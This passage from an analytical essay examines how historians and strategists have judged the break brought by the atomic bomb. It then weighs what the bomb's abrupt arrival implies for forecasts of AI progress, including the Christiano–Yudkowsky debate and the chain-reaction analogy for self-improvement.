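The missile dates seem to be when countries put them into service, since a Soviet missile of this kind had already flown in 1957. The British entry is for missiles bought from the United States. The Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union didn't test a true one until 1955, so the American lead was one year or three, depending on which Soviet test is counted.

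Spying probably brought the first Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. Without it, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years, and the United States might have had 300 to 400 bombs when it ended. That would have been enough to carry out the Harmon Report's attack more than twice, but by the report's reasoning the Soviet army could still have overrun Western Europe at the start of the war. The hydrogen bomb removed most of the doubt about what an attack could achieve, but the American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter than the four years Christiano thought decisive.

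## How have historians and strategists judged the break?

Within months of Hiroshima, one well-known American writer on air power was calling the atomic bomb just another bomb, while a group at Yale was finishing a book called *The Absolute Weapon*. Both sides knew roughly what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they disagreed about which of its effects mattered, and most later disputes have been about the same question. Historians and strategists have dated the break to March 1945, the Japanese surrender or the 1960s, depending on the measure they choose, and some doubt that there was much of a break.

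### Brodie and the end of defence

Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the bomb had changed the character of war. Frederick Dunn, who wrote the introduction, thought the scientists had squeezed perhaps several decades of work into a very short time. AI Impacts calculates a far larger jump of 7,000 years, but it compares the bomb with the whole history of explosives, while Dunn was comparing the project with the pace at which nuclear research would otherwise have gone.

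Bernard Brodie, the book's editor, began with the estimate that one to ten bombs could destroy any city in the world. He thought ten bombs of the Nagasaki type would end New York's usefulness to the national economy, even though the city covered 365 square miles, and that it would make little military difference if the true number was twenty. Brodie knew that one large explosion wastes much of its energy, but he thought the bomb had energy to spare.

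Cities had previously survived air attack by shooting down some of the attackers and absorbing the rest. On 28 August 1944, the best day for the defences against German flying bombs, 101 approached England and only four reached London. Londoners would not have admired that record, Brodie wrote, if the four had been atomic. If each missile has a chance p of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that none of n missiles gets through is

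$$(1-p)^n$$

If four in every 101 missiles got through on average, as they did that day, London would have had less than a 2 percent chance of stopping all 101. To have an even chance, the defences would have had to stop 99.3 percent of missiles on average.

Some Army Air Forces officers had tried to play down the atomic bomb by saying that two days of routine bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. Brodie agreed, but replied that the 500 or more bombers needed for that could destroy 500 cities the size of Hiroshima in the same time if each carried an atomic bomb.

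In his chapter on military policy, Brodie concluded that the military had so far existed mainly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." A country could do this by making sure it could strike back after an attack. Retaliation didn't have to be certain, because a good chance of losing its own cities would be enough to deter an aggressor. Having more bombs than the enemy would matter relatively little.

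Brodie judged the break by whether a country could still protect its cities. The American stockpile was still tiny, so nobody could yet fight the war he described. The War Department's *Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* maintained that the United States would still need armies, navies and air forces and that the tactics of earlier wars would still apply, which was a fair description of the next few years.

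Brodie also thought that no likely change in the bomb's power could matter as much as the difference between atomic and ordinary explosives, since one bomb would wipe out a small or medium-sized city with or without such a change. Eight years later, political leaders clearly thought that the hydrogen bomb's extra power mattered. But strategists went on dating the break to 1945. RAND's *Implications of Nuclear Weapons in Total War* (1957) says that aircraft only added a third kind of warfare to those on land and at sea, and that strategists were still waiting for the standard work on air war when the atomic bomb changed everything.

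### De Seversky's ten tons

Alexander de Seversky, the Russian-born aviator who wrote the wartime best-seller *Victory Through Air Power*, visited Hiroshima and Nagasaki and then told American reporters in Tokyo that the bomb was only a big advance in demolition. According to *Time*, he blamed much of the damage on flimsy construction and said that in an American city of steel and concrete the bomb would have done no more damage than ten tons of TNT. He also thought two hundred B-29s with ordinary bombs could have done the same damage in Japan.

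The second claim is close to the Strategic Bombing Survey's estimate of 210 aircraft for Hiroshima. The first claim is badly wrong for most buildings. The Nagasaki bomb did structural damage to brick buildings out to about 6,000 feet. By the cube-root rule, a ten-ton bomb would do comparable damage out to only about 470 feet, or over about 1/160 of the area. Steel frames are stronger than brick walls, but American cities had many brick buildings.

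De Seversky judged the atomic bomb by physical damage, but he applied that measure unevenly. Wooden houses made Hiroshima an easy target for the bomb, but they made Japanese cities at least as easy a target for incendiaries, and both weapons would have done less damage in Chicago.

### Blackett's four hundred bombs

The British physicist Patrick Blackett, who had worked on military operations during the war, made a much more careful case in *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948), published in America as *Fear, War, and the Bomb*. He won the Nobel Prize the same year. According to Fowler's *P.M.S. Blackett* (1949), Blackett counted one atomic bomb as equal to 2,000 tons of ordinary explosive.

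Torrey, in *Letter on Blackett's Book*, quotes Blackett's calculation, based on the bombing of Germany. The Allies had dropped 1.3 million tons of bombs on the country without a decisive result. Blackett estimated that about 400 improved atomic bombs would do the same material damage. The Soviet Union was far larger and had more people, so he thought a decisive attack on it would take thousands of atomic bombs.

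The number of atomic bombs that match the Allied campaign depends on the conversion:

| Basis of the conversion | Ordinary bombs per atomic bomb, in tons | Atomic bombs to match 1.3 million tons |
|---|---|---|
| Energy alone, at 20 kilotons | 20,000 | 65 |
| Blackett's improved bomb | 3,250 | 400 |
| Blackett's general figure | 2,000 | 650 |
| The Survey's estimate for physical damage at Hiroshima | 1,600 | about 810 |

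Blackett's figures hold up well. By the two-thirds rule, a bomb equivalent to 3,250 tons of conventional bombs instead of 2,000 needs about twice the energy, or roughly 40 kilotons. The average American bomb had reached 32 kilotons by 1950. His critics had a stronger case against how he used the figures.

Volta Torrey, a journalist who had helped write the Survey's reports, objected that Blackett had taken the wrong lesson from them. The Survey concluded that Allied air power had been decisive. Much of the bombing had achieved little, but attacks on the right targets had achieved a great deal. The Allies began bombing Germany's synthetic fuel plants in May 1944, when the German air force was using 195,000 tons of aviation fuel a month. By November it was using 41,000. Ten of those plants made 80 percent of the country's aviation fuel. An attacker who had known this at the start might have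 needed far less than 1.3 million tons of bombs.

Torrey also saw no reason why a country twice the size should need twice as many bombs, since an elephant, though much bigger than a mouse, also has only one heart. William Laurence of the *New York Times* had counted targets and arrived at fifty bombs, one for each of the forty Soviet cities with more than 200,000 people and ten more for the largest cities and the Caucasus oil fields.

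Informed public estimates of what would defeat the Soviet Union ranged from fifty bombs to thousands. The secret Harmon Report, finished a month after Torrey's letter appeared, supported Blackett's view over Laurence's, concluding that even 133 bombs were unlikely to force a surrender. In 1955 the American stockpile passed 2,000 bombs, the low end of Blackett's estimate, and by then their average yield exceeded a megaton. Blackett's scepticism was sound for the weapons of 1948 but out of date within about seven years.

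*Russia and the Bomb* (1948), an anonymous review in The Spectator, attributed much of the quarrel to the word "decisive". Probably no weapon has ever been decisive in the sense that it could conquer an equal opponent on its own, but the atomic bomb had a better claim than any other weapon to reliably giving one of two equal sides the advantage. The reviewer doubted that the Allies would have risked landing in Normandy if they had known that Germany had even two or three bombs, because the invasion depended on landing its supplies in a single small area. Blackett's conversion into average tonnage does not account for this kind of case.

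It also leaves out time, since the Allies had spread their 1.3 million tons over years and Germany rebuilt while the bombing continued. Lord Cherwell, who had been Churchill's scientific adviser, complained that Blackett dismissed the difference between such gradual bombing and destruction everywhere at once. Fowler thought the book deserved a fair hearing despite its sympathy for the Soviet position, but he also found it hard to believe that atomic bombing would not be far more effective than the bombing of the last war.

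### When did the bomb become special?

In *Endings*, the first chapter of *Five Days in August* (2007), Michael Gordin argues that many of the people handling the first atomic bombs saw them as better firebombs, which were more powerful and needed fewer aircraft but did not change the nature of war. They came to see the bomb as unique only after 14 August, when Japan surrendered and the bomb seemed to be the reason.

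Gordin traces how the meaning of the bomb "working" changed. Before Hiroshima, people meant that it would explode. After Hiroshima, they meant that it might shorten the war by a few months, perhaps making the invasion planned for November unnecessary. They did not mean that it had ended the war until after the surrender.

The preparations for a third bomb are his best evidence. Almost nobody expected two bombs to be enough. Crews and scientists on Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers flew, were preparing for another attack, most likely on Tokyo around 19 August, and they stayed ready until Japan signed the surrender documents on 2 September. Tinian was also the base for much of the firebombing, so the airmen there had good reason to see the atomic and firebombing raids as parts of one campaign.

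Gordin judges the break by what contemporaries expected of the weapon and how they handled it. This test works better for the airmen than for their superiors. In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told the committee advising on the bomb to see it as a new relationship of man to the universe and not simply as a weapon. Wellerstein notes that the planners of the atomic attacks put more weight on the terror of the spectacle than the planners of the fire raids did. Gordin acknowledges that those close to the scientists thought the bomb special from the beginning because it used fission.

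The survivors could hardly have judged how new the bomb was. According to *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, they knew only that there had been a tremendous explosion, and even the Japanese government did not know that the bomb worked on a new principle until Truman announced it.

Truman's behaviour counts against dating the start of the break to 14 August. On 10 August he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission, telling his cabinet that he couldn't bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. Conventional bombing, however, continued until the last day of the war. In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Wellerstein argues that Truman probably hadn't understood before the attack that Hiroshima was a city full of civilians, and that he spent much of the rest of his presidency keeping the bomb out of military hands. In 1948 Truman told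 his advisers that the bomb wasn't a military weapon and that they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon.

In the book, Wellerstein measures the break by who may decide to use the weapon. By that measure, it came four days before the surrender, at least for Truman. No comparable rule about who could decide ever applied to incendiaries.

### The break of March 1945

In *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory*, Mark Selden argues that the important break came before the atomic bombs, when the air force began burning whole cities and so changed the American way of war. In his view, the atomic bombs continued that practice. He finds no sign of public revulsion at the change in the United States or Europe. The tonnage dropped on Japan rose from 13,800 tons in March to 42,700 in July, which is more than the combined yield of the two atomic bombs, about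 36,000 tons of TNT.

Selden measures what armed forces allow themselves to do to civilians. His strongest evidence is that American aircraft bombed and burned towns in Korea and Indochina on an enormous scale, while no country has used an atomic bomb in war since Nagasaki. Area bombing was therefore the innovation of 1945 that shaped later fighting.

The United States threatened to use atomic bombs in Korea and Vietnam but didn't, while it used napalm freely. This fact can also support the opposite conclusion, because it suggests that American leaders thought the two weapons were different. Selden would reply that people learned to see them that way, and his earlier *Bombs Bursting in Air* (2014) gives some reasons. American officials released pictures of the mushroom cloud and the flattened cities, which displayed American power, but their censors in occupied Japan banned close-up photographs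 of the victims of either kind of bombing. Japanese officials also preferred to talk about the atomic bomb, because it suggested that no government could have protected its people and drew attention away from Japan's own conduct in the war.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Hiroshima at 67*, largely agrees with Selden about morality. He writes that the Americans had already crossed the moral line, through many small decisions, by burning people in their tens of thousands. He thinks nuclear weapons became a new moral problem later, once they were mounted on long-range rockets and had yields that ordinary bombs could not match.

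Two years later, when he compared Tokyo with Hiroshima, Wellerstein disagreed with the view that the weapons were equivalent in their effects, because the atomic bomb was much deadlier to the people in the area it hit. He therefore sees continuity in the choice of target and a real break in the chance of survival. These views are consistent, but they allow him to be quoted on either side.

### Edgerton's comparison

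In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), a history of technology that focuses more on use than on invention, David Edgerton judges a technology's importance by how much difference it makes compared with the best alternative. A spectacular invention may matter little if something more ordinary could have done the job. He doubts that the atomic bomb was worth its cost during the war, since it destroyed two cities when ordinary bombers were already destroying dozens.

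Figures from the air war give a rough idea of what was sacrificed to build the atomic bomb. An average fire raid destroyed 1.8 square miles and cost about $23 million, assuming that delivering bombs cost $10 a pound. The $1.83 billion spent on the atomic bomb would have paid for about 80 more raids, which could have burned about 140 square miles, compared with the 6.5 square miles destroyed by the two atomic bombs.

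That is a poor return, but the calculation makes the alternative look too good. By July 1945 American planners were running short of cities worth burning, so another 80 raids would have achieved much less than the first 93. The calculation also assigns the whole cost of the programme to two bombs, although the factories went on producing more. And if the atomic bombs shortened the war by even nine days, they saved as much as they had cost. Judging them by Edgerton's measure therefore depends on the disputed question of why Japan surrendered.

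### What the surrender can show

The main events took less than four days. The first atomic bomb exploded over Hiroshima on the morning of 6 August. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and invaded Manchuria, which Japan occupied, early on the 9th. Later that morning the six men who directed Japan's war met in Tokyo, and during the meeting they learned that a second atomic bomb had hit Nagasaki. They split three to three over what terms to demand. Emperor Hirohito broke the deadlock that night in favour of surrender, provided he kept his throne.

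In *The Shock of the Atomic Bomb and Japan's Decision to Surrender* (1998), the historian Sadao Asada argues that the bomb led Japan to surrender. On 8 August, before the Soviet attack, Hirohito told his foreign minister that the new weapon made it impossible to go on and that the war must end soon. Asada also argues that the bomb gave the army an excuse, since officers who could not admit they had been outfought could say they had lost to science.

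Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gives more weight to the Soviet attack. Japanese leaders had hoped that Moscow would mediate and get them better terms than unconditional surrender. That hope survived Hiroshima but ended when the Soviets invaded Manchuria. Ward Wilson argues from the timing, since the council took more than two days to meet about Hiroshima but met within hours of the Soviet invasion. He adds that Japan's plan for one great battle against an American landing made some sense after Hiroshima, but none once a second great power was attacking from the other side.

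The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The foreign minister had asked for a meeting on 8 August, but it slipped to the next day because one member was unavailable. Hirohito's explanations are also inconclusive. His broadcast to the nation on 15 August mentioned a new and cruel bomb but not the Soviet Union, while his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet Union but not the bomb. He may have given each audience the reason it would most easily accept.

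The two causes are also hard to separate because one affected the other. Hasegawa found that Stalin brought his attack forward by two days after Hiroshima because he feared Japan would surrender before he could join the war. Blackett had argued that the Americans hurried to use the bomb before the Soviet attack, which was due in early August, and that the bombing was the opening move of the Cold War. Fowler thought the Americans dropped the bomb on 6 August because it was ready. The Naval Submarine League, which is hostile to Blackett, credits him with starting the revisionist case and complains that he never considered the casualties of an invasion.

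In *Rain of Ruin* (2025), Richard Overy treats the fire raids, the atomic bombs and the surrender as a single story. He doubts that any one blow forced Japan to surrender. Its leaders also faced blockade, hunger, ruined cities and the fear of unrest at home, and they still needed a political process that would let them end the war. Overy judges the bombing by its effect on that process, and he sees the atomic bombs as one pressure among several.

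Each account implies a different size for the break. If Asada is right, one bomb moved the emperor when the burning of more than sixty cities had not. But the face-saving explanation depends more on the bomb being new and scientific than on the damage it did. The bomb could not have had that effect in a second war, because it would no longer have been new. If Hasegawa and Wilson are right, Japan's leaders reacted to Hiroshima much as they had to earlier raids. That would be good evidence of continuity in what bombing cities could achieve against a government willing to let its people suffer, but little evidence about a war between two countries with the bomb.

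The bomb's energy per kilogram and the number of aircraft needed to destroy a city are the same whether the bomb or the Soviet entry into the war did more to make Japan surrender. The surrender is also poor evidence for how much effect either one had, because Hiroshima and the Soviet entry came less than three days apart, when Japan was already close to defeat.

### Was there a nuclear revolution?

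Political scientists use "nuclear revolution" to mean a change in relations between states. Vieluf (2021), in *Review*, names Brodie, Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis as its leading theorists. Jervis set out the theory most fully in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989).

Jervis argued that a country used to have to defeat its enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a strong army or navy protected the people behind it. Once two countries both have nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, each can destroy the other regardless of who is winning the war. Neither can then gain enough from all-out war to justify the destruction, and extra weapons add little. Jervis expected such countries to avoid fighting each other, to be cautious in crises and to leave existing borders mostly alone.

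Jervis judges the break by whether military victory can still protect a country. This test depends little on the size of the first bombs, and it puts the break well after 1945. The United States could not have destroyed the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, and the Soviet Union could not reliably have struck back at American cities until around the early 1960s, when it had enough long-range bombers and missiles.

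In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), John Mueller argued that states had behaved much as they would have without the bomb. In his view, the Second World War had already shown the great powers how destructive another such war would be, and the two strongest were fairly content with its outcome. He accepted that nuclear weapons made a third world war even less attractive, but compared this to the difference between jumping from the fiftieth floor and jumping from the fifth, since either would deter anyone who wanted to live.

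Brodie had supplied an answer in 1946. He wrote that people in the 1930s felt a deeper revulsion against war than in any earlier period because they remembered the last one, yet war came anyway. Mueller can reply that it took Hitler to start it, and Brodie himself blamed unusually irresponsible dictators. But Brodie added that those dictators and their generals had expected to lose little by aggression. Leaders can believe that about a conventional war, as several did in 1939 and 1941, but it is much harder to believe when the other side can destroy their cities in an afternoon. The alarm of American, British and Soviet leaders after the hydrogen bomb tests also suggests that they saw more than a worse version of a war they already wanted to avoid. Still, nobody can test Mueller's claim directly, because it is about a history that didn't happen.

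The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press accept more of the theory. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2021), they ask why countries with nuclear weapons have not relaxed. If these weapons make a country safe, it should be able to end its arms races, loosen its alliances and stop competing for strategic territory, but the superpowers did none of these things for long during the Cold War. The Hamiltonian Journal's *The Nuclear Bubble* notes that Lieber and Press accept the other half of the theory, that war between two sides able to destroy each other has become unwinnable.

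Lieber and Press attribute the rivalry to the difficulty of reaching and keeping that position. A government cannot be sure how much retaliation will deter an enemy, and it has to worry that better sensors and more accurate missiles will one day let the enemy find and destroy its weapons before it can use them. A country with weaker conventional forces may also plan to use nuclear weapons early to avoid losing, so its rivals have to prepare for that. Brodie had expected that the side with more bombs would gain little from them, but the United States built thousands more during the 1950s.

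Lieber and Press judge the break by how hard states compete, and they find mostly continuity. Providence's *Solving the Nuclear Puzzle* (2020) summarises their view as an enormous increase in destructive power that left the logic of war and strategy intact. A review in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, *The myth of the nuclear revolution* (2021), answers that weapons able to end civilisation cannot be treated like any others, because both sides share the risk of destruction. Lieber and Press don't dispute that nuclear weapons could end civilisation, but they deny that governments have drawn the conclusions Jervis expected.

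*Just Like Yesterday* (2023) reviews their book with three others that question the nuclear revolution, and finds that some of the theory survives in its critics' arguments. If both sides are vulnerable, the fear that a small war could get out of control still discourages them from starting one, even while they keep building weapons. The pressure to compete also varies. A country with a distant or weak rival has less reason to fear a surprise attack on its arsenal than the United States and the Soviet Union had, and a modest force may be enough to let it relax.

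## What can one exception show about other technologies, including AI?

Christiano and Korzekwa agree that nuclear weapons were a sudden jump but draw different lessons from it. Christiano argues in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that the bomb is hardly evidence against gradualism, because a gradualist who knew the physics wouldn't have expected smooth progress. Korzekwa thinks the case should make people more worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

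How much the bomb counts against gradualism depends on what a gradualist would have predicted. Suppose the rival view is that large jumps are common. Learning that explosives jumped should then multiply the odds in favour of the rival view by

$$\frac{P(\text{jump} \mid \text{jumps are common})}{P(\text{jump} \mid \text{gradualism})}$$

If the gradualist and the rival would both have given the jump a 95 percent chance, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the bomb is not evidence for either view. If the gradualist would have given it 5 percent and the rival 50 percent, the ratio is 10 in the rival's favor.

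Whether a gradualist would have expected the jump depends on when they made the forecast. By the summer of 1941 the MAUD committee had calculated roughly what a bomb would do, so an informed gradualist would have expected it. In 1937 nobody knew about fission, and a gradualist would have extended the record of chemical explosives and been wrong by a factor of thousands. Christiano's defence therefore works for 1941, but people forecasting AI may be in the same position as forecasters in 1937, because they can't rule out a discovery that nobody has made yet.

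A better defence is that such discoveries are rare. Christiano made this argument in a 2021 conversation with Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, arguing against Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could become dangerous very suddenly. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aircraft, trains or solar panels, and asked for any example besides nuclear weapons of a technology with such a sudden impact. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' aircraft. Christiano answered that aircraft had to get much better before they mattered, and that by then they were becoming an industry.

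Christiano called the bomb "the outer limit of what looks plausible", a case in which someone can spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage. Four years later, President Trump announced a $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure, according to The Week's *The artificial general intelligence dilemma* (2025). That is more than Christiano's figure, but AI companies have sold weaker systems along the way, much as a gradualist would expect, whereas the Manhattan Project delivered nothing usable until the end.

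Most first versions of a technology are nearly useless, but the first atomic bomb was usable because the Americans had too little uranium and too little time to build a bad one first. This leads Korzekwa to worry, in a post for AI Impacts and the comments beneath it, that a multi-billion-dollar state project could likewise produce a new AI capability that is a global danger in its first version.

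One commenter objected that AI may be more like large ships and tall buildings, where the record holder is mostly a bigger version of something that already exists. Korzekwa thought this possible, and granted that there may be no clear "first version" of the AI that changes the world. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in the cost of experiments. Researchers can test an idea on a small, cheap model before paying for a large one, whereas nobody could get a small nuclear explosion from a few grams of uranium. In this respect AI is closer to the laser, whose inventors could start with a poor version.

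### Measures chosen before and after the fact

An anonymous commenter on Korzekwa's post argued that for any invention, somebody can find a measure and a time span over which progress looks smooth. Saying that progress was smooth therefore explains nothing, because no possible history could contradict it. The commenter predicted that if people survive a sudden takeoff of self-improving AI, a future blogger will draw a curve to show that each version was only a modest improvement on the last.

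Korzekwa replied that the post described a pattern that usually holds, not a law, and that nuclear weapons were an exception. This is a fair defence of the post, but the charge also applies to gradualism in general. Yudkowsky complained similarly to Christiano that there must be some graph on which even the atomic bomb looks like business as usual, especially one that plots destruction per dollar and includes the whole cost of the industry.

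One way to test the charge is to ask which measures people were already using, or could easily have named, before Hiroshima.

| Measure | Who had a use for it before August 1945 | What the atomic bomb changed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram | Chemists trying to improve on TNT | 2,500-fold rise |
| Energy of one bomb | Designers of very large bombs such as Grand Slam | 2,300-fold rise |
| City area destroyed per bomber | Air force planners | 80-fold to 450-fold rise |
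| City area destroyed per month | Air force planners | No jump in August |
| Cost of delivering explosive energy to a target | Army Ordnance, as Oppenheimer believed | Fall by a factor of about 2 with the whole project included, or about 16 for one more bomb at $25 million |

Anyone asked in 1940 to name a measure of progress in explosives would probably have chosen energy per kilogram or something close to it. A gradualist who predicted steady progress on that measure would have been wrong within five years. Gradualism can therefore be shown to be wrong, as long as its supporters choose the measure in advance.

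Cost is the measure most open to suspicion of having been chosen after the fact, because it is one of the measures on which the jump shrinks most. But gradualists could have defended choosing it in 1940, since their argument is about what buyers get for their money. The surviving price data are too poor to show whether it would have supported their view.

Progress in the board game Go offers a cleaner test, because somebody drew the graph beforehand. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and many people took this as a sudden leap. In their 2021 conversation Yudkowsky worried that someone had fiddled with the measure afterwards until the result looked predictable. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on Elo, a rating calculated from the results of games, and AlphaGo's successor was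 about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five:

$$D = \frac{3{,}200}{200} - 5 = 11 \text{ years}$$

Part of the gain came from more computing power, and matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences. Christiano first estimated the lead at about 5 years and later raised that to about 10, which is right at the threshold below which AI Impacts ignores discontinuities. The measure chosen in advance showed a real jump, but a much smaller one than the bomb's.

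Sometimes a smooth trend on one measure is enough to predict a jump on another. Grace gives the example of the intercontinental missile, which coasts for most of its flight and so must start at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and anyone following both trends could have foreseen that the speed of delivering a weapon across the ocean would jump once rockets had the range. In 1957 the shortest delivery time between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

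Korzekwa makes a related point about the second transatlantic telegraph cable, which counts as a huge discontinuity because the first had worked so badly. A forecaster at the time would have asked how soon someone would pay for another attempt, or how long it would take to get an ordinary cable working. Extrapolating from the earlier data points would have helped much less.

### What the sun could prove in 1870

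The anonymous commenter advised ignoring trends and studying physical limits. Precise measurements of atomic masses, available in the early twentieth century, would have revealed far more about nuclear weapons than any history of explosives. An online dialogue takes this idea back to the late nineteenth century, with two imaginary researchers arguing about future "Uncontrollable Super-Powerful Explosives". One is a gradualist, and the other is a "catastrophist" who expects a sudden and dangerous break.

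In a reader's summary set in 1870, the gradualist says that explosives have already had their great leap with black powder and dynamite, and expects small improvements from now on because so many people are working on them in so many ways. The catastrophist points to the sun as proof that a far stronger source of energy exists. The gradualist answers that the sun is probably a ball of gas heated by its own collapse, and that nobody could use that source without building a star. But William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had calculated that gravity could keep the sun shining for only some tens of millions of years, and many geologists thought the Earth was much older. If they were right, the sun must have had another source of energy.

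The researchers could have estimated how strong that source was. If the sun has mass M and has given off power L for a time t, then each kilogram has supplied on average

$$\frac{E}{M} = \frac{L\,t}{M}$$

The sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. Over 300 million years, an age that some geologists would have accepted, that is nearly 2 million megajoules per kilogram, or about 400,000 times the energy of TNT. A sun made of coal would have burned out in about 4,000 years, even with oxygen supplied from outside.

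The catastrophist also argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the new source, once people learned to use it, turned out to be about as strong as the best existing explosive. If it could be anywhere from equally energetic to ten million times as energetic, with each tenfold step equally likely, the chance that it is less than ten times as energetic is only one in seven. Even a tenfold improvement would have equalled about 2,000 years of progress on AI Impacts' trend.

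This is a good argument for a large store of energy, but a much weaker argument for a bomb. The sun's output of 0.0002 watts per kilogram is several thousand times less than a human body's, so the sun is no evidence that anyone could release its energy all at once. The sun also runs on fusion, while the first bombs used fission, which nobody in 1870 had any reason to suspect. The catastrophist could reasonably have said that a vastly stronger explosive might be possible, but not when it would come or whether anyone could build it.

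One reader objected that the dialogue cherry-picks its example, since a catastrophist could have made the same argument for personal jetpacks or routine trips to Mars and been wrong. The author replied that readers were supposed to forget that nuclear weapons exist and judge each argument by what people knew at the time. This reply defends the dialogue's logic, but it doesn't show how often such arguments turn out to be right. Finding that out would require collecting nineteenth-century forecasts of this kind, including the forgotten ones. Jetpacks are also an imperfect counterexample, because forecasters had no natural example of one to cite.

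In the comparison with AI, the human brain plays the role of the sun. A catastrophist sees the brain as proof that some qualitatively better way of thinking exists, which AI researchers might suddenly discover. A gradualist sees a larger version of an animal brain, plus a culture that accumulates knowledge. A catastrophist in 1870 could cite Kelvin's calculation, which showed that no known source of energy could have powered the sun if the Earth was old enough. Nobody has a comparable proof that larger and better-trained versions of existing AI systems must fall short of human intelligence.

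### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky's best-known nuclear comparison concerns Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago, not the strength of explosives. As Yudkowsky (2008) recounts in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Fermi had calculated that the multiplication factor k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, the team withdrew the last control rod in stages. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. In mid-afternoon, Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold.

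During that run, k was 1.0006. Had it been 0.9994, each stray neutron would have started a chain averaging 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700 fissions, before dying out. A difference of about a tenth of a percent in k determines whether the reaction levels off or keeps growing.

Fermi had time to react only because a small share of the neutrons come late, seconds or more after the fission that produced them. At a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the reaction can't grow without these late neutrons, and it takes about 1,150 generations of roughly a tenth of a second each to double. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the margin of safety at about 0.65 percent. Beyond that margin, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, too fast for anyone to stop it by pushing a rod back in.

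Yudkowsky suggests that AI could cross a similar threshold. As people make AI systems more capable, little may seem to change until the systems are good enough at AI research that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. After that, progress would accelerate too quickly for people to respond. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement.

Grace warns against confusing the nuclear chain reaction with the jump in the history of explosives. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions, but chemical ones, and the jump in 1945 came from a new source of energy. The Chicago pile used slow neutrons, and Frisch and Peierls had shown that a slow-neutron explosion would be about as strong as ordinary high explosive. A runaway pile could therefore have wrecked itself and contaminated part of the city without setting a record for explosive power. So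 comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which arrived abruptly, doesn't justify concluding that AI will arrive abruptly too.

Yudkowsky called the reactor comparison inexact. A uranium pile repeats the same step, while each improvement to a program has to be new. The people building the pile also set k, by adding layers and moving rods. In a self-improving AI, the system's growing ability would change k too. It could rise because more capable systems do better research, or fall because the easy improvements run out.

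A commenter on the 2008 post objected that Fermi had a precise model and predicted the exact layer at which the pile would go critical, while Yudkowsky had no such model of AI. The pile's output changed abruptly, but the quantity 1 − k shrank gradually toward zero as the pile grew, so Fermi could use measurements on a smaller pile to estimate roughly where it would reach zero. Nobody has yet found a comparable quantity for AI.

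The online supplement accepts this and makes it the main lesson. The Chicago experiment had few visible safety measures, and it ended well because Fermi understood the reaction, whereas nobody understands AI nearly as well. Even good understanding can have gaps. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 had three times the predicted yield because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel was inert.

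### Manhattan Projects for AI

In the mid-2020s, politicians who compared AI to the bomb were mostly thinking of the effort behind the bomb and the power it promised. A commission of the US Congress proposed a "Manhattan Project-style" programme for superintelligence in 2024, and the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, later said the country was at the start of a new Manhattan Project. Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, quoted in The Week, warned that such a project rests on the assumption that rivals will accept a lasting imbalance instead of acting to prevent it. The history of the bomb supports their warning, since Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima.

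In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison, calling nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. They argue that nobody can miss a nuclear explosion, whereas people will keep disagreeing about whether a given system is AGI. They also argue that the bomb changed the world at once, while AI will take decades to spread through the economy. They add that hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI models, so a country that gets ahead won't stay ahead for long.

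They are right about the explosion, but they overstate how quickly the bomb took effect. The United States had 13 bombs in 1947 and could not have destroyed the Soviet Union for several more years. In that respect, the bomb also had to be built in large numbers before it mattered. One of Christiano's readers drew the opposite contrast, noting that bombs took years to mass-produce while software is trivial to copy. Copies of an AI model still need chips to run, but a company can put a better model into use much faster than the Americans could build bombs.

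Several papers on international security also suggest that AGI's arrival would be less clear-cut than the bomb's. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps sees much of the danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments could misjudge one another. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, though it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people. In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), Dumbacher expects AGI to follow the path of earlier innovations that are not physical weapons.

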